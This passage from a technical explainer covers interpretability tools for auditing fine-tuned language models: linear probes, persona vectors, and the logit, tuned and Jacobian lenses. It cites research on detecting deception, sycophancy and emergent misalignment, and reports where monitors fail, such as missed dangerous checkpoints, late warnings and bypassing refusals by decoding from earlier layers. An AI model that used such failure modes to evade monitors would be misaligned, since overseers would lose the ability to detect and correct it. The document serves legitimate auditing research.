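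The difference of means may also hold up better when the text changes. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), the two methods classified medical questions about equally well in most writing styles, but in one style the difference of means was better in all four models, by 0.07 AUROC on average. The difference of means also usually works better for steering, which means adding the direction to a model's activations while it runs. In all six combinations of model and concept that Sadeghi and Becker tested, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection was.

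The difference of means is the sensible default for most audits because it requires no training and is more likely to come out the same on new examples. A logistic probe is worth adding when the groups overlap and the auditor has plenty of labelled data similar to the prompts being audited.

### Choosing the position and the layer

Bajwa and Poesio tested how these choices interact in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They looked at deception, sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false claim) and high-stakes situations, in which a mistake by the model could have serious consequences. They made five probes by combining the two methods with different ways of handling tokens. Some probes used only the last token, some averaged over all tokens, and one version of the logistic probe learned how much weight to give each token. The table shows the best AUROC among the five, first on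 held-out examples of the same kind as the training data and then on data that differed from it. For sycophancy, the second test set differed only slightly from the training data. It came from the same collection and had the same format, but its claims were about arithmetic.

| Behaviour | Layer | Same kind of data | Other data | Best probe on other data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.722 | Logistic, average over tokens |
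| High-stakes situations | 20 | 0.996 | 0.774 | Logistic, average over tokens |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.976 | 0.879 | Difference of means, last token |

The best token position to probe depended on where the evidence appeared in the text. Stakes are a property of a whole conversation, and the three probes that used every token beat the two that used only the last one. The sycophancy examples all followed a template in which candid and sycophantic replies differed mainly in the final word, so averaging over tokens diluted the signal. The difference of means won in the bottom row, but this is hard to interpret because the template may explain it. Bajwa and Poesio also didn't check how well their probes separated sycophantic replies from replies that agreed with a user who was right, so some of the 0.879 could come from detecting agreement of any kind.

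The drop between the two columns of scores is the more important result for auditing. The columns don't show how widely the deception scores varied between test sets. The best probe scored 0.992 on a test set where honest and deceptive answers had identical wording and only the system prompt differed, as in the training data. The best score was 0.706 on another set, where characters with a reason to lie gave different answers. A perfect score on held-out examples from the auditor's own template is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on ordinary conversations.

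The exact layer can matter less than the table suggests. For deception, AUROC on the training data was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Sadeghi and Becker chose a layer in advance, about 44% of the way through each of three models, and its average AUROC was within 0.004 of the best layer's. If an auditor has too few examples to choose a layer properly, one near the middle is a reasonable guess.

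But the best layer can change a lot with the prompt. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, trained logistic probes to tell which of six emotions a text expressed, reading the last token at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt was only a tweet, the probes did best at layers 3 to 7, with 57% accuracy, and got slightly worse after that. When the prompt also included an instruction to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising and peaked at 81% in layers 25 to 27. The model uses the last token to predict what comes next, so there is little need for it to gather the emotion there unless the prompt tells it to name the emotion.

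The instruction didn't always help. A longer version with the same meaning brought the peak back down to 58%, for unclear reasons. On texts a language model had written to express particular emotions, the probes reached 97% with or without the instruction. An auditor should therefore choose the layer using prompts in the same format as the audit's. A layer chosen on prompts that ask "Is this reply flattering?" may be a poor place to look for flattery when a user has only pasted in a poem.

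### Persona vectors

*Persona vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, automated this procedure. Given a trait's name and a short description, the pipeline generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, collects the model's responses, and subtracts the average activations of one set from those of the other. Later work that builds on the method averages over the tokens of each response and uses a judge model to discard responses that don't show the intended behaviour. Chen and colleagues focused on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up information), and also tried politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. When they steered the model with a vector, it began to show the corresponding trait.

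Trait vectors have been proposed as a way to monitor a model's character, and Karny and colleagues measured how well this works. They had a language model write system prompts that asked for a trait at levels from 1 to 5, with five prompts at each level, and projected the activation at the last token of each prompt onto the trait's vector. The requested level explained between 73% and 90% of the variance in the projections for empathy, sociability, formality, humour and toxicity. It explained 56% to 57% for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination.

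These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer with the best average result on the same prompts. The figures also compare the projection with the prompt's instructions rather than the model's behavior, and a model can represent an instruction to be toxic but refuse to follow it. The weak result for hallucination makes sense, since a model can be told to invent facts but usually does so uninstructed, when it lacks the answer. Traits that people can adopt at will may be the easiest to extract from contrasting prompts. Scores also depended on things other than the trait, since shorter system prompts with the same meaning produced larger projections.

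A more ambitious use of trait directions is to predict what fine-tuning will do. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that produced unwanted traits, sometimes unexpectedly. For example, training on wrong answers to maths problems made a model more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination. The changes in behaviour correlated strongly with how far the activations shifted along the matching persona vectors. They could also predict the changes before training by measuring how far the responses in a dataset differed from the model's own responses along the vector. In a large collection of real conversations, training on the samples with the largest difference along the sycophancy vector produced the most sycophantic model. The prediction still worked after they filtered out samples that openly showed the trait.

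Nghiem and colleagues tested whether a persona vector could detect emergent misalignment, in which narrow training, such as on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They saved 468 copies of four models at regular intervals during 36 training runs, and called a copy dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. A monitor based on the "evil" vector missed 3.7% of the dangerous copies but raised a false alarm on 25.5% of the safe ones. Its AUROC was 0.939.

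Replacing that one vector with seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, cut misses to 1.8% and false alarms to 2.0%, with an AUROC of 0.989. Much of this gain came from a more flexible way of turning projections into predictions. With the kind of linear model the "evil" monitor used, the seven directions reached an AUROC of only 0.936.

A cruder baseline, which measured only how far the average activation had moved in any direction, gave an AUROC of 0.959, better than the "evil" vector. In these experiments, then, a large shift along a persona vector might show only that training had changed the model a lot. To check whether their seven directions captured anything more specific, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on the same questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with harmless ones. In Llama, the harmless training moved the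 activations 72% as far along the seven directions as the dangerous training did, but the monitor predicted only 21% as much misalignment. So the pattern across several traits carried information about the content of the training, and it was harder to misread than a single projection would have been.

The monitor rarely gave advance warning. Across the 24 runs in which a model became dangerous, the monitor raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

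### Using a direction after further training

An auditor often computes a trait direction in the original model and applies it to the fine-tuned one. This works only if the fine-tuned model still represents the trait along roughly the same direction.

Some trait directions appear early in training and persist. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors from 17 published copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B, saved throughout pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The first usable vectors appeared after just 0.22% of pretraining. Traits developed at different rates. The vector for evil was close to full strength early on, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end. Vectors from early copies could still steer the finished chat model.

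An early vector can still be a poor probe. The first vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final direction for the same trait. If a model shifts along the final direction, a projection onto an early vector records about 30% of the shift, which unrelated changes could easily obscure. Low similarity is less of a problem for steering, because the researcher can choose how strongly to push.

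Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that a model's truthfulness direction survived later training, while another direction mostly didn't. They compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has only been through pretraining, with the Instruct version, which Meta trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They computed each version's truthfulness direction as the difference between its mean activations on true and false statements. The two directions were very similar and almost interchangeable as probes. On statements about cities, a probe from the base model classified the Instruct model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.7% for the Instruct model's own probe. Across six datasets, the two probes' accuracies never differed by more than four percentage points.

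The refusal direction in each model was the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The base model's direction had a very low cosine similarity with the Instruct model's. Adding the Instruct model's own direction made it refuse all of 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them. In an intermediate version trained only on example conversations, adding the base model's direction led to refusals of 85% of harmless requests, but removing that direction didn't stop the model from refusing harmful ones.

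A likely explanation is that pretraining already teaches a model to tell true statements from false ones, so further training need not change how it does so. Refusal is different because models learn it largely from further training. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, compared with 98% for the Instruct model, so the difference between harmful and harmless requests in the base model may mostly have reflected their subject matter.

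A direction from the original model should stay useful if fine-tuning makes the model do more of something it could already do when asked, such as flattering a user or favouring owls. It is less reliable if fine-tuning teaches a behaviour that the original model hardly has. Even for general aspects of character, it can matter a great deal which model the direction is computed from. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measures how far a fine-tuned model had moved along a direction associated with its usual assistant character. The shift was about 0.06 standard deviations using the direction from the original model, and about 0.63 using the direction recomputed in the fine-tuned model.

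Recomputing the direction in the fine-tuned model can hide the trait. Suppose training has made a model flatter everyone, whatever the system prompt asks for. The responses to the "frank" prompts will then contain flattery too, and it will cancel when the auditor subtracts the averages. The original model can still produce both flattering and frank responses, so it gives a cleaner direction for a trait that is always active. It is best to compute the direction in both models and take the cosine between the two directions. If the cosine is high, the choice of model hardly matters, but if it is low, a small projection onto the original direction is weak evidence that the trait is absent.

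A monitor may need a new threshold when the training method changes, even if its direction still separates dangerous models from safe ones. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated their monitor on models with low-rank adapters, then applied it to fully fine-tuned models. It still ranked dangerous copies above safe ones well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but at the old threshold it missed more than a fifth of the dangerous ones. It failed altogether on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't restore reliable results. The monitor measures change from an original model, so an auditor needs an original that doesn't already have the trait.

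## Why the two methods can disagree

An auditor who runs both methods on the same fine-tuned model may find that a probe easily detects an owl preference while "owl" never rises in the logit lens, or the reverse. The methods may both be working correctly, because each compares an activation with a direction, and the two directions come from different sources.

### The lens as a direction probe

The lens's logit for a token is the dot product of the token's unembedding row with the normalized activation. The result is the same if the learned weights in RMSNorm multiply the row instead of the activation. Writing $\tilde u_v$ for the row of token $v$ after this change and $\text{rms}(h_\ell)$ for the root mean square of the activation's entries,

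$$z_{\ell,v} = \frac{\tilde u_v \cdot h_\ell}{\text{rms}(h_\ell)} = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert \tilde u_v \rVert \cos(h_\ell, \tilde u_v) .$$

A lens logit is therefore a cosine similarity, multiplied by the length of the token's row and by a constant that is the same for every token. The margin between "owl" and "cat" is a projection onto one direction, divided by the size of the activation:

$$z_{\ell,\text{owl}} - z_{\ell,\text{cat}} = \frac{(\tilde u_{\text{owl}} - \tilde u_{\text{cat}}) \cdot h_\ell}{\text{rms}(h_\ell)} .$$

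Apart from the division, a direction probe makes the same calculation, $h \cdot \hat v$. The lens takes its direction from the unembedding matrix, which was trained to predict the next token from last-layer activations, while the probe takes its direction from the auditor's examples. The lens also uses the same unembedding rows at every layer, whereas the auditor can compute a new trait direction for each layer.

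Row length can affect the lens's results. If two words have the same positive cosine with an activation, the one with the longer row gets the higher logit. In the counting study described earlier, Garcia found that 84% of the tokens in Qwen3-8B's vocabulary have longer rows than the average digit. On the test prompts, the right digit was never the model's top choice out of the full vocabulary. Tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their direction made it the top choice 26.5% of the time, about the same as when the model could choose only among digits. A trait word with a short row could rank low for the same reason, so it helps to choose control words with rows of similar length and to rely on the margin.

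### Two failures in three dimensions

In a simplified example without normalization, activations have only three entries. The row for "owl" is (1, 0, 0) and the row for "cat" is (0, 1, 0), so the margin is the activation's first entry minus its second.

Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by (0, 0, 3), and the auditor's trait direction is (0, 0, 1). The shift has a cosine of 1 with the trait direction, the highest possible value. But it doesn't change the first two entries, so the margin between "owl" and "cat" stays the same.

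Suppose fine-tuning shifts the activation by (1, 0, 0), and the trait direction is (0.1, 0, 0.995). The auditor could get this direction if the third entry represents woodland and most of the examples with the trait were also about woodland. The cosine between the shift and the trait direction is only 0.1, but the margin rises by 1, which multiplies the odds of "owl" against "cat" by about 2.7.

| Shift | Trait direction | Cosine | Change in margin | Odds of "owl" against "cat" |
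|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | Unchanged |
| (1, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0.995) | 0.1 | +1 | Multiplied by 2.7 |

A cosine of 0.1 is harder to dismiss in a real model than in three dimensions, because in 4,096 dimensions it would be well above the typical value for two random directions.

Normalization also lets the shift (0, 0, 3) affect the lens's output indirectly. If the activation starts at (2, 1, 0), the shift makes it (2, 1, 3), and its root mean square rises from 1.29 to 2.16. After division, "owl" still beats "cat", but the margin falls from 0.77 to 0.46. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons, the individual units in feed-forward blocks, that work in much this way in GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B. They write mostly along directions that barely affect the logits through the unembedding matrix, but they change the output through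 the final normalization. According to *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium changed the spread of the model's predictions much more than their quality. The model's confidence can therefore change across all words without changing the order of "owl" and "cat".

The methods can disagree even when their directions match, because a probe's accuracy depends on a change's consistency as well as its size. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.01 to the first entry on every prompt, and that entry otherwise varies by only about 0.001. A probe on the first entry would separate the two models perfectly, but the odds of "owl" against "cat" would rise by only 1%. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related point that a linear probe can score highly on a variable that accounts for only a small share of the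 variance in the activations.

### An example from counting

Garcia studied a case in a real model, Qwen3-8B, that is close to the first row of the table. The prompts asked how many times a passage mentioned an animal, such as a cat. Garcia applied the lens at all 36 layers on 500 of these prompts and, for each layer, took the number from 1 to 20 with the highest logit as the lens's answer.

When Garcia averaged the activations over all the mentions of the animal, the lens did best at layer 21, where it was right 23.4% of the time. The true count was always 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 12, each about equally often, so always guessing the same one of these numbers would have been right about 17% of the time. A probe on the same kind of averaged activation reached an $R^2$ of 0.997.

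Comparing an $R^2$ with an accuracy can explain only a little of this gap. In a related test on counts from 1 to 9, Garcia trained a probe on the last token of the prompt at layer 2, and its rounded answer was right 96% of the time. The lens at the last token peaked at 41.6%, at layer 26. Depth doesn't explain the gap either, because the probe's $R^2$ for the averaged activations was 0.977 at the first layer and stayed above 0.99 from layer 6 to the last layer.

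The directions explain at least part of the disagreement. The average cosine between the probe's direction and the output rows for the number tokens was 0.016 in magnitude, compared with 0.013 for random directions, and a permutation test found no significant difference ($p = 0.79$). As a check, Garcia trained another probe to predict the token the model was about to write. Its direction had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, so high dimensionality doesn't prevent alignment when the model uses the information to choose a word.

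The result is a little less clear for the difference of means. Its cosine with the number rows in the last five layers was 0.038, about three times the random average but only a third of the cosine for the token the model was about to write. Garcia treats this value as near random.

The lens's low score was also a fairly accurate forecast of the model's behaviour. On these prompts, the model's own choice among the numbers was right just 38.6% of the time, close to the lens's peak at the same position. (The 13.7% mentioned earlier comes from different prompts.)

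Garcia suggests that the misalignment comes from how models learn their output rows. Training pushes the row for "3" towards the activations that usually come before a "3", and most of these occur in dates, lists and other text unrelated to counting. In support of this, training the digit rows on sums such as "3+4=7" barely changed their alignment with the count direction, while training them on counting increased it from 0.007 to 0.028 and raised accuracy to 51.5%.

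Later layers can also carry information from an unaligned direction to an aligned one. When Garcia trained a low-rank adapter on the model's attention matrices, the count direction at layer 2 stayed as unaligned as before. But the median rank of the right digit at the last layer rose from about 55,000th to first across three training runs combined, though it reached only 838th in one run. A probe at layer 2 would have found the count before and after this training, but only the lens would have shown that the model had started to use it.

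The logit lens is better suited to detecting an owl preference than a count, because a learned trait by definition shows in behaviour. A model can't output "owl" more often unless the word's probability rises somewhere, and at the last layer the lens gives exactly that probability. If the auditor looks at a position where the model would choose an animal, the lens must show the preference by the last layer. It may show nothing at other positions or in earlier layers.

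### Alignment with words and the effects of steering

If a direction is aligned with an output word, adding it to an activation should make the model more likely to write that word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) used this idea to predict where steering works. Billa wrote 24 sets of prompts with single-token answers and divided each set into two classes by answer. For each set, Billa measured how often the lens ranked the right answer first at each layer, then steered the model with a difference of means and recorded how much the target answer's probability rose. Sets with higher peak lens accuracy tended to show larger steering effects, with a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

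Some of this correlation arises because sets on which the lens scored zero also showed almost no steering effect. Among sets with a peak lens accuracy above 10%, the correlation was at least 0.84 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. The lens and the steering test also measured the same output tokens, so some agreement is expected.

Billa also trained a small nonlinear network at each layer to adjust the activation before it went through the unembedding matrix. Comparing the network with the lens gives three regimes:

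- **Neither recovers the answer.** Billa concludes that the activation doesn't represent the concept yet, so no steering method can work.
- **Only the network recovers it.** The activation represents the concept, but steering with a difference of means fails.
- **The lens recovers it.** Steering with a difference of means works.

Billa also tested five larger families of prompts, on topics such as arithmetic and geography. One family, sequences to continue such as the days of the week, gives an example of the middle regime in Gemma-2-2B. The network recovered 91% of the answers at layer 5, but the lens recovered none before layer 18. Steering at layer 13, the middle of the model, had no effect.

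Billa describes such concepts as nonlinearly encoded, but they may simply lie along directions that aren't aligned with output words. The network passes its result through the model's unembedding matrix, so it would still beat the lens if it only rotated the activation. Billa also reports that a logistic probe, which is linear, was more than 93% accurate at every layer, including early layers where steering did nothing. That accuracy fits the simpler explanation, but it is weak evidence if the probe used the same five families, because the target answers were so rare that always answering "no" would have been right 88% to 99% of the time.

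It is also unclear how much of the network's success came from information in the model's activations. On the geography prompts, the network was right every time at its best layer, while Gemma-2-2B was right only 60% of the time. Either the activations held many answers that the model did not output, as in the counting study, or the network learned some of the answers during its own training.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) found cases that contradict Billa's rule. Nadaf tested six models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or putting a verb in the past tense. The steering direction was the average activation on prompts with 15 worked examples minus the average on prompts with none. Nadaf counted steering as successful if accuracy was above 10%, and the lens as successful if the right token was among the top ten on more than 10% of prompts at some layer.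 Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1.

The two studies added different kinds of direction. Billa's directions separated one answer, such as "Spanish", from other answers to similar prompts. Nadaf's separated prompts that demonstrated a task from prompts that didn't, so they seem to work more like an instruction to do the task. When Nadaf translated them into vocabulary words, the result was mostly meaningless fragments, even for directions that steered with more than 90% accuracy. They also usually worked best in early layers, between layers 2 and 8, which left the later layers to compute the answer. A direction for flattery may be more like Nadaf's directions than Billa's. If so, it could greatly change a model's behaviour without being aligned with any word.

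Some of Nadaf's ten cases may result from how the study scored answers. The most striking case is capital cities in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Steering reached 88% accuracy, but without steering the right token was in the lens's top ten at most 5.6% of the time, at the last layer. The lens gives the model's own prediction at that layer, so the unsteered model was rarely about to write the token Nadaf was looking for. Steering, however, counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens. Even during steering, the right token was in the lens's top ten at most 7.8% of the time. If that figure covers the last layer, most of the correct answers must have come after the first token or started with a different token from the expected one.

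### What a short word list leaves out

The lens did not show the shift (0, 0, 3) partly because the imaginary vocabulary had only two words. Qwen3-8B has 151,936 unembedding rows for its 4,096 dimensions, so almost any shift will change some token's logit. But the auditor may not be tracking that token, or may not recognize what the change means.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives in the logits. They showed image-processing models a scene with several objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was there. They then trained probes to recover other facts about the scene from the residual stream, the final logits, or the logits for the two main answers, "yes" and "no", at every layer. For the layer-by-layer logits, they used the tuned lens, which corrects for depth. The table gives results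 for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated images. The two middle rows use the same number of values, two per layer.

| Input to the probe | Colour of the object | Shape of the object | Average error in number of background objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, best layer | 85% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Two logits at every layer | 62% | 93% | 1.13 |
| Same number of top final logits | 85% | 98% | 1.27 |
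| Top two final logits | 14% | 37% | 1.78 |
| Chance | 12% | 33% | 2.00 |

The two highest final logits contained almost no information about the object's colour, but with a few dozen more, the colour could be recovered as well as from the residual stream. Many of these logits belonged to words that weren't plausible answers to the question. Facts about the background were harder to recover, but still partly recoverable.

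An auditor who tracks "owl" and a few other animals is in a similar position to a probe with only two logits. If their margins stay flat, the trait could still be affecting the logits of other tokens. To find it there, the auditor would need labelled examples and a trained probe, and a linear probe on logits is just another direction probe. If the probe gives the logits weights $w$, its score is

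$$w \cdot z = (W_U^{\top} w) \cdot \text{norm}(h) ,$$

which is the dot product of the normalized activation with the direction $W_U^{\top} w$.

### Separating method from depth

Auditors often apply the logit lens to late layers and probes to earlier ones, because each method tends to work best at those depths. If the results differ, the cause could be the method or the depth.

The meaning of the lens's output depends on the layer. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of two Gemma 2 models into component features, and translated each feature into words with the lens. In the first half of the layers, these words tended to match the text that activated the feature. In the last third, they tended to match the words that the model became more likely to write when the feature was strengthened. Features in between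 usually did neither, and few features did both. For example, one layer-8 feature translated as "primary" and responded to that word in the text. Strengthening it made the model write "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". An "owl" in the lens at an early layer may therefore only mean that the prompt mentions owls.

Results can change with depth even when the method stays the same. *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) reported that harmful content could be decoded from the earlier layers of a safety-trained chat model even when its final answer was a refusal. The researchers took the first token of the response from an earlier layer, skipping the layers after it. The best single layer raised the share of harmful requests that the model began to answer only from 39% to 40%. But different layers led to answers to different requests, and about 55% of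 requests got an answer from at least one layer. Some of that increase may come from trying each request many times.

If an auditor finds nothing with the lens at layer 28 but gets a clear signal from a probe at layer 12, they should also try a probe at layer 28 and the lens at layer 12. If the probe works at layer 28, the trait is recoverable there, and the lens missed it because of the trait's direction or the lens's word list. If the probe also fails at layer 28, the information may have changed form or disappeared between the two layers, and the original comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

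To compare the methods fairly, the auditor runs both at every layer on activations from the same prompts and token positions. The auditor fixes the word list and computes the trait directions on one set of examples, then scores both methods on another. The lens margin and the projection each give one number per example, so the auditor can calculate an AUROC for each method at every layer and plot both against depth.

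*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* followed part of this design in its analogy experiment, applying both the lens and the probe at every layer of the same model. A difference in the layers tested therefore can't explain why the probe usually detected the answer at an earlier layer than the lens did.

A control can show how much of a probe's score comes from its own training. Nadaf trained nonlinear probes to recover the answers from activations, then trained identical probes with the answers shuffled across inputs. On questions about the colours of objects, the real probes had the right answer in their top ten 82% to 88% of the time. The probes trained on shuffled answers did at least as well, at 88% to 99%. There are only a few common colours, so a probe can list them all without using the activation. Without this control, Nadaf would have reported that the colour was recoverable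 in all six models.

The auditor can also calculate the cosine between the trait direction and the lens's direction for "owl" minus "cat" at each layer, and compare it with Garcia's two benchmarks. If it is close to the value for random directions, the trait direction isn't aligned with those words. If it is close to the value for a probe for the token the model is about to write, the two directions are about as aligned as can be expected, and the auditor should look for another reason if the methods disagree.

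The activations may still contain the trait even if both methods fail at every layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which nonlinear probes recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. The nonlinear probe also failed to recover the answer in five of Nadaf's ten cases where only steering worked.

The table below lists the explanations that each combination of results leaves open for an owl preference.

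| Logit lens | Direction probe | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model represents the preference along a direction that is at least partly aligned with output words. Alternatively, both methods are responding to owls in the prompts. Later layers may also cancel the signal before it affects the answer. |
| Positive | Negative | The examples gave a poor trait direction, or fine-tuning changed the direction along which the model represents the preference. The model may favour the word "owl" without the broader interest in owls that the examples captured. In early layers, the lens may be showing a word from the prompt. |
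| Negative | Positive | The preference lies along a direction that isn't aligned with output words, or not yet at this layer. The word list may be too short, or the model may not be about to name an animal at this position. The probe may also have learned some other difference between the examples, or found information that the model doesn't use. |
| Negative | Negative | The model doesn't have the preference, or the prompts don't activate it. The auditor may have chosen the wrong positions or layers. The model may also represent the preference in a form that neither the word list nor a single direction captures. |

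## Vocabulary readouts for earlier layers

Suppose a model represents an owl preference along one direction at layer 12, and later layers convert that direction into a higher logit for "owl". The logit lens may not reveal the preference at layer 12, and a direction probe usually helps only an auditor who already suspects it. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are designed to produce readable words at earlier layers by applying an approximation of the later layers to the activation before the unembedding matrix.

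### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. It gives each layer a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, and calculates

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big) .$$

The model's own weights stay frozen while training adjusts $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the lens's probabilities and the model's final ones. KL divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical. According to the documentation for the *Tuned Lens* software, this correction is necessary because representations may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens.

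This training objective is a problem for auditing. In "The logo could show the", the word after "logo" is "could", even if the activation at "logo" already contains information about owls. A tuned lens that gave "owl" much probability there would match the model's prediction less closely, so training pushes it to leave "owl" out.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, observed this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. One prompt required the model to identify a planet as Mars before giving its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from layer 38 onwards, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. "Mars" appeared only at some layers, and lower in the ranking. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens differed from the logit lens almost entirely because of the offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every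 prompt. Its better predictions at those layers therefore came from what usually follows in text and carried little information about the activation.

### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026, uses the average effect that a small change in an activation has on the model's final layer, rather than learning to predict the output.

The calculation starts with one prompt. It finds how a small change in each entry of the activation at position $t$ would affect every entry of the final residual stream, at $t$ and at each later position. For each pair of positions, these derivatives form a matrix called a Jacobian. The number in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which entry $i$ of the final residual stream changes with entry $j$ of the activation at $t$. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, gives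 these derivatives with one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream.

The next step is to average the matrices over positions and prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right] .$$

Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, from text similar to pretraining data. As few as ten prompts were enough to beat the two older lenses on their tests. A Jacobian from a single prompt depends partly on how the model uses the information in that text. Averaging over many prompts mostly keeps the effects that recur across texts.

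Finally, the lens multiplies an activation by this matrix and translates the result into words:

$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big) .$$

If $J_\ell$ were the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this readout would be the logit lens. For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the word lists.

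Since the average covers later positions, a word can rank highly long before the model would write it. In one example, a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and added, "all my pain is gone". At the word "is", before the model had begun its reply, the lens's top words included "unsafe" and "dangerous". When the dose was a standard 1,000 mg, the top words included "safe" and "safely". "Owl" might also appear while the model is still reading the request for a logo.

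### A direction for every token

In the three-entry model from the previous section, with the rows (1, 0, 0) for "owl" and (0, 1, 0) for "cat", the shift (0, 0, 3) left the logit lens's margin unchanged. Now suppose that later layers, on average, add half of the third entry to the first:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

Multiplying the shift by $J$ gives (1.5, 0, 3). The margin of "owl" over "cat" rises by 1.5, which multiplies the odds by about 4.5.

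The auditor gets the same answer by first multiplying the row for "owl" by $J$, which gives (1, 0, 0.5), and then taking the dot product with the original shift. In general, each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in layer $\ell$'s activations that corresponds to one token, so the Jacobian lens is a set of direction probes, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The table compares the direction each method uses to look for a token $v$ or, in the last row, a trait. As before, $\tilde u_v$ includes the normalization weights.

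| Method | Direction at layer $\ell$ | Where the direction comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | $\tilde u_v$ | The unembedding matrix |
| Tuned lens | $A_\ell^{\top}\tilde u_v$, plus a constant in the score | Training to match the final prediction |
| Jacobian lens | $J_\ell^{\top}\tilde u_v$ | The average effect of the later layers |
| Difference of means | $\mu_\ell^{+} - \mu_\ell^{-}$ | The auditor's examples |

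The Jacobian lens needs no labelled examples, but its directions can change from layer to layer. An auditor who already suspects that the model has learned a trait involving owls can skip the vocabulary ranking and compute the cosine similarity between each activation and the "owl" direction.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made matrices for eight models. A fine-tuned version of one of these models may need its own matrix, since fine-tuning could have changed the later layers that $J_\ell$ approximates.

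### Which layers become readable

In Sonnet 4.5, the word lists were mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. They were informative from about layer 38 to layer 92, and after that they mainly showed the next token.

An experiment by Gurnee and colleagues shows the last two stages. They told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the Jacobian lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near the top. In the final layers, the top entry became "edly", the rest of the word the model was writing. An auditor who used the Jacobian lens only in the final layers would learn little more than the logit lens shows.

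The noise in the first third may arise because early activations contain nothing that the model could put into words, or because the lens fails to translate what they do contain. The post *R-lens* tests the second explanation with a modified lens of the same name. Computing the Jacobian for an early layer requires a backward pass through nearly the whole model, and errors can build up on the way. The R-lens changes some of the rules for this backward pass, such as by treating the divisor in the normalization as a constant, but leaves the model's outputs the same.

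With this change, some concepts appeared much earlier. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the Jacobian lens. At "Verona", it ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, where the Jacobian lens ranked it below 1,000th. The R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its lead grew with model size. On nearly every model, removing the R-lens's directions for the intermediate concept from the activations also reduced answer accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions.

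So at least part of the noise at early layers comes from the method. But the examples are facts closely tied to a word the model has just read, and an owl preference that depends on the whole request may not form so early. The post notes that most of these concepts also show up in the Jacobian lens at later layers. It recommends the R-lens mainly for following a computation from layer to layer, and less for checking whether a concept is present at all.

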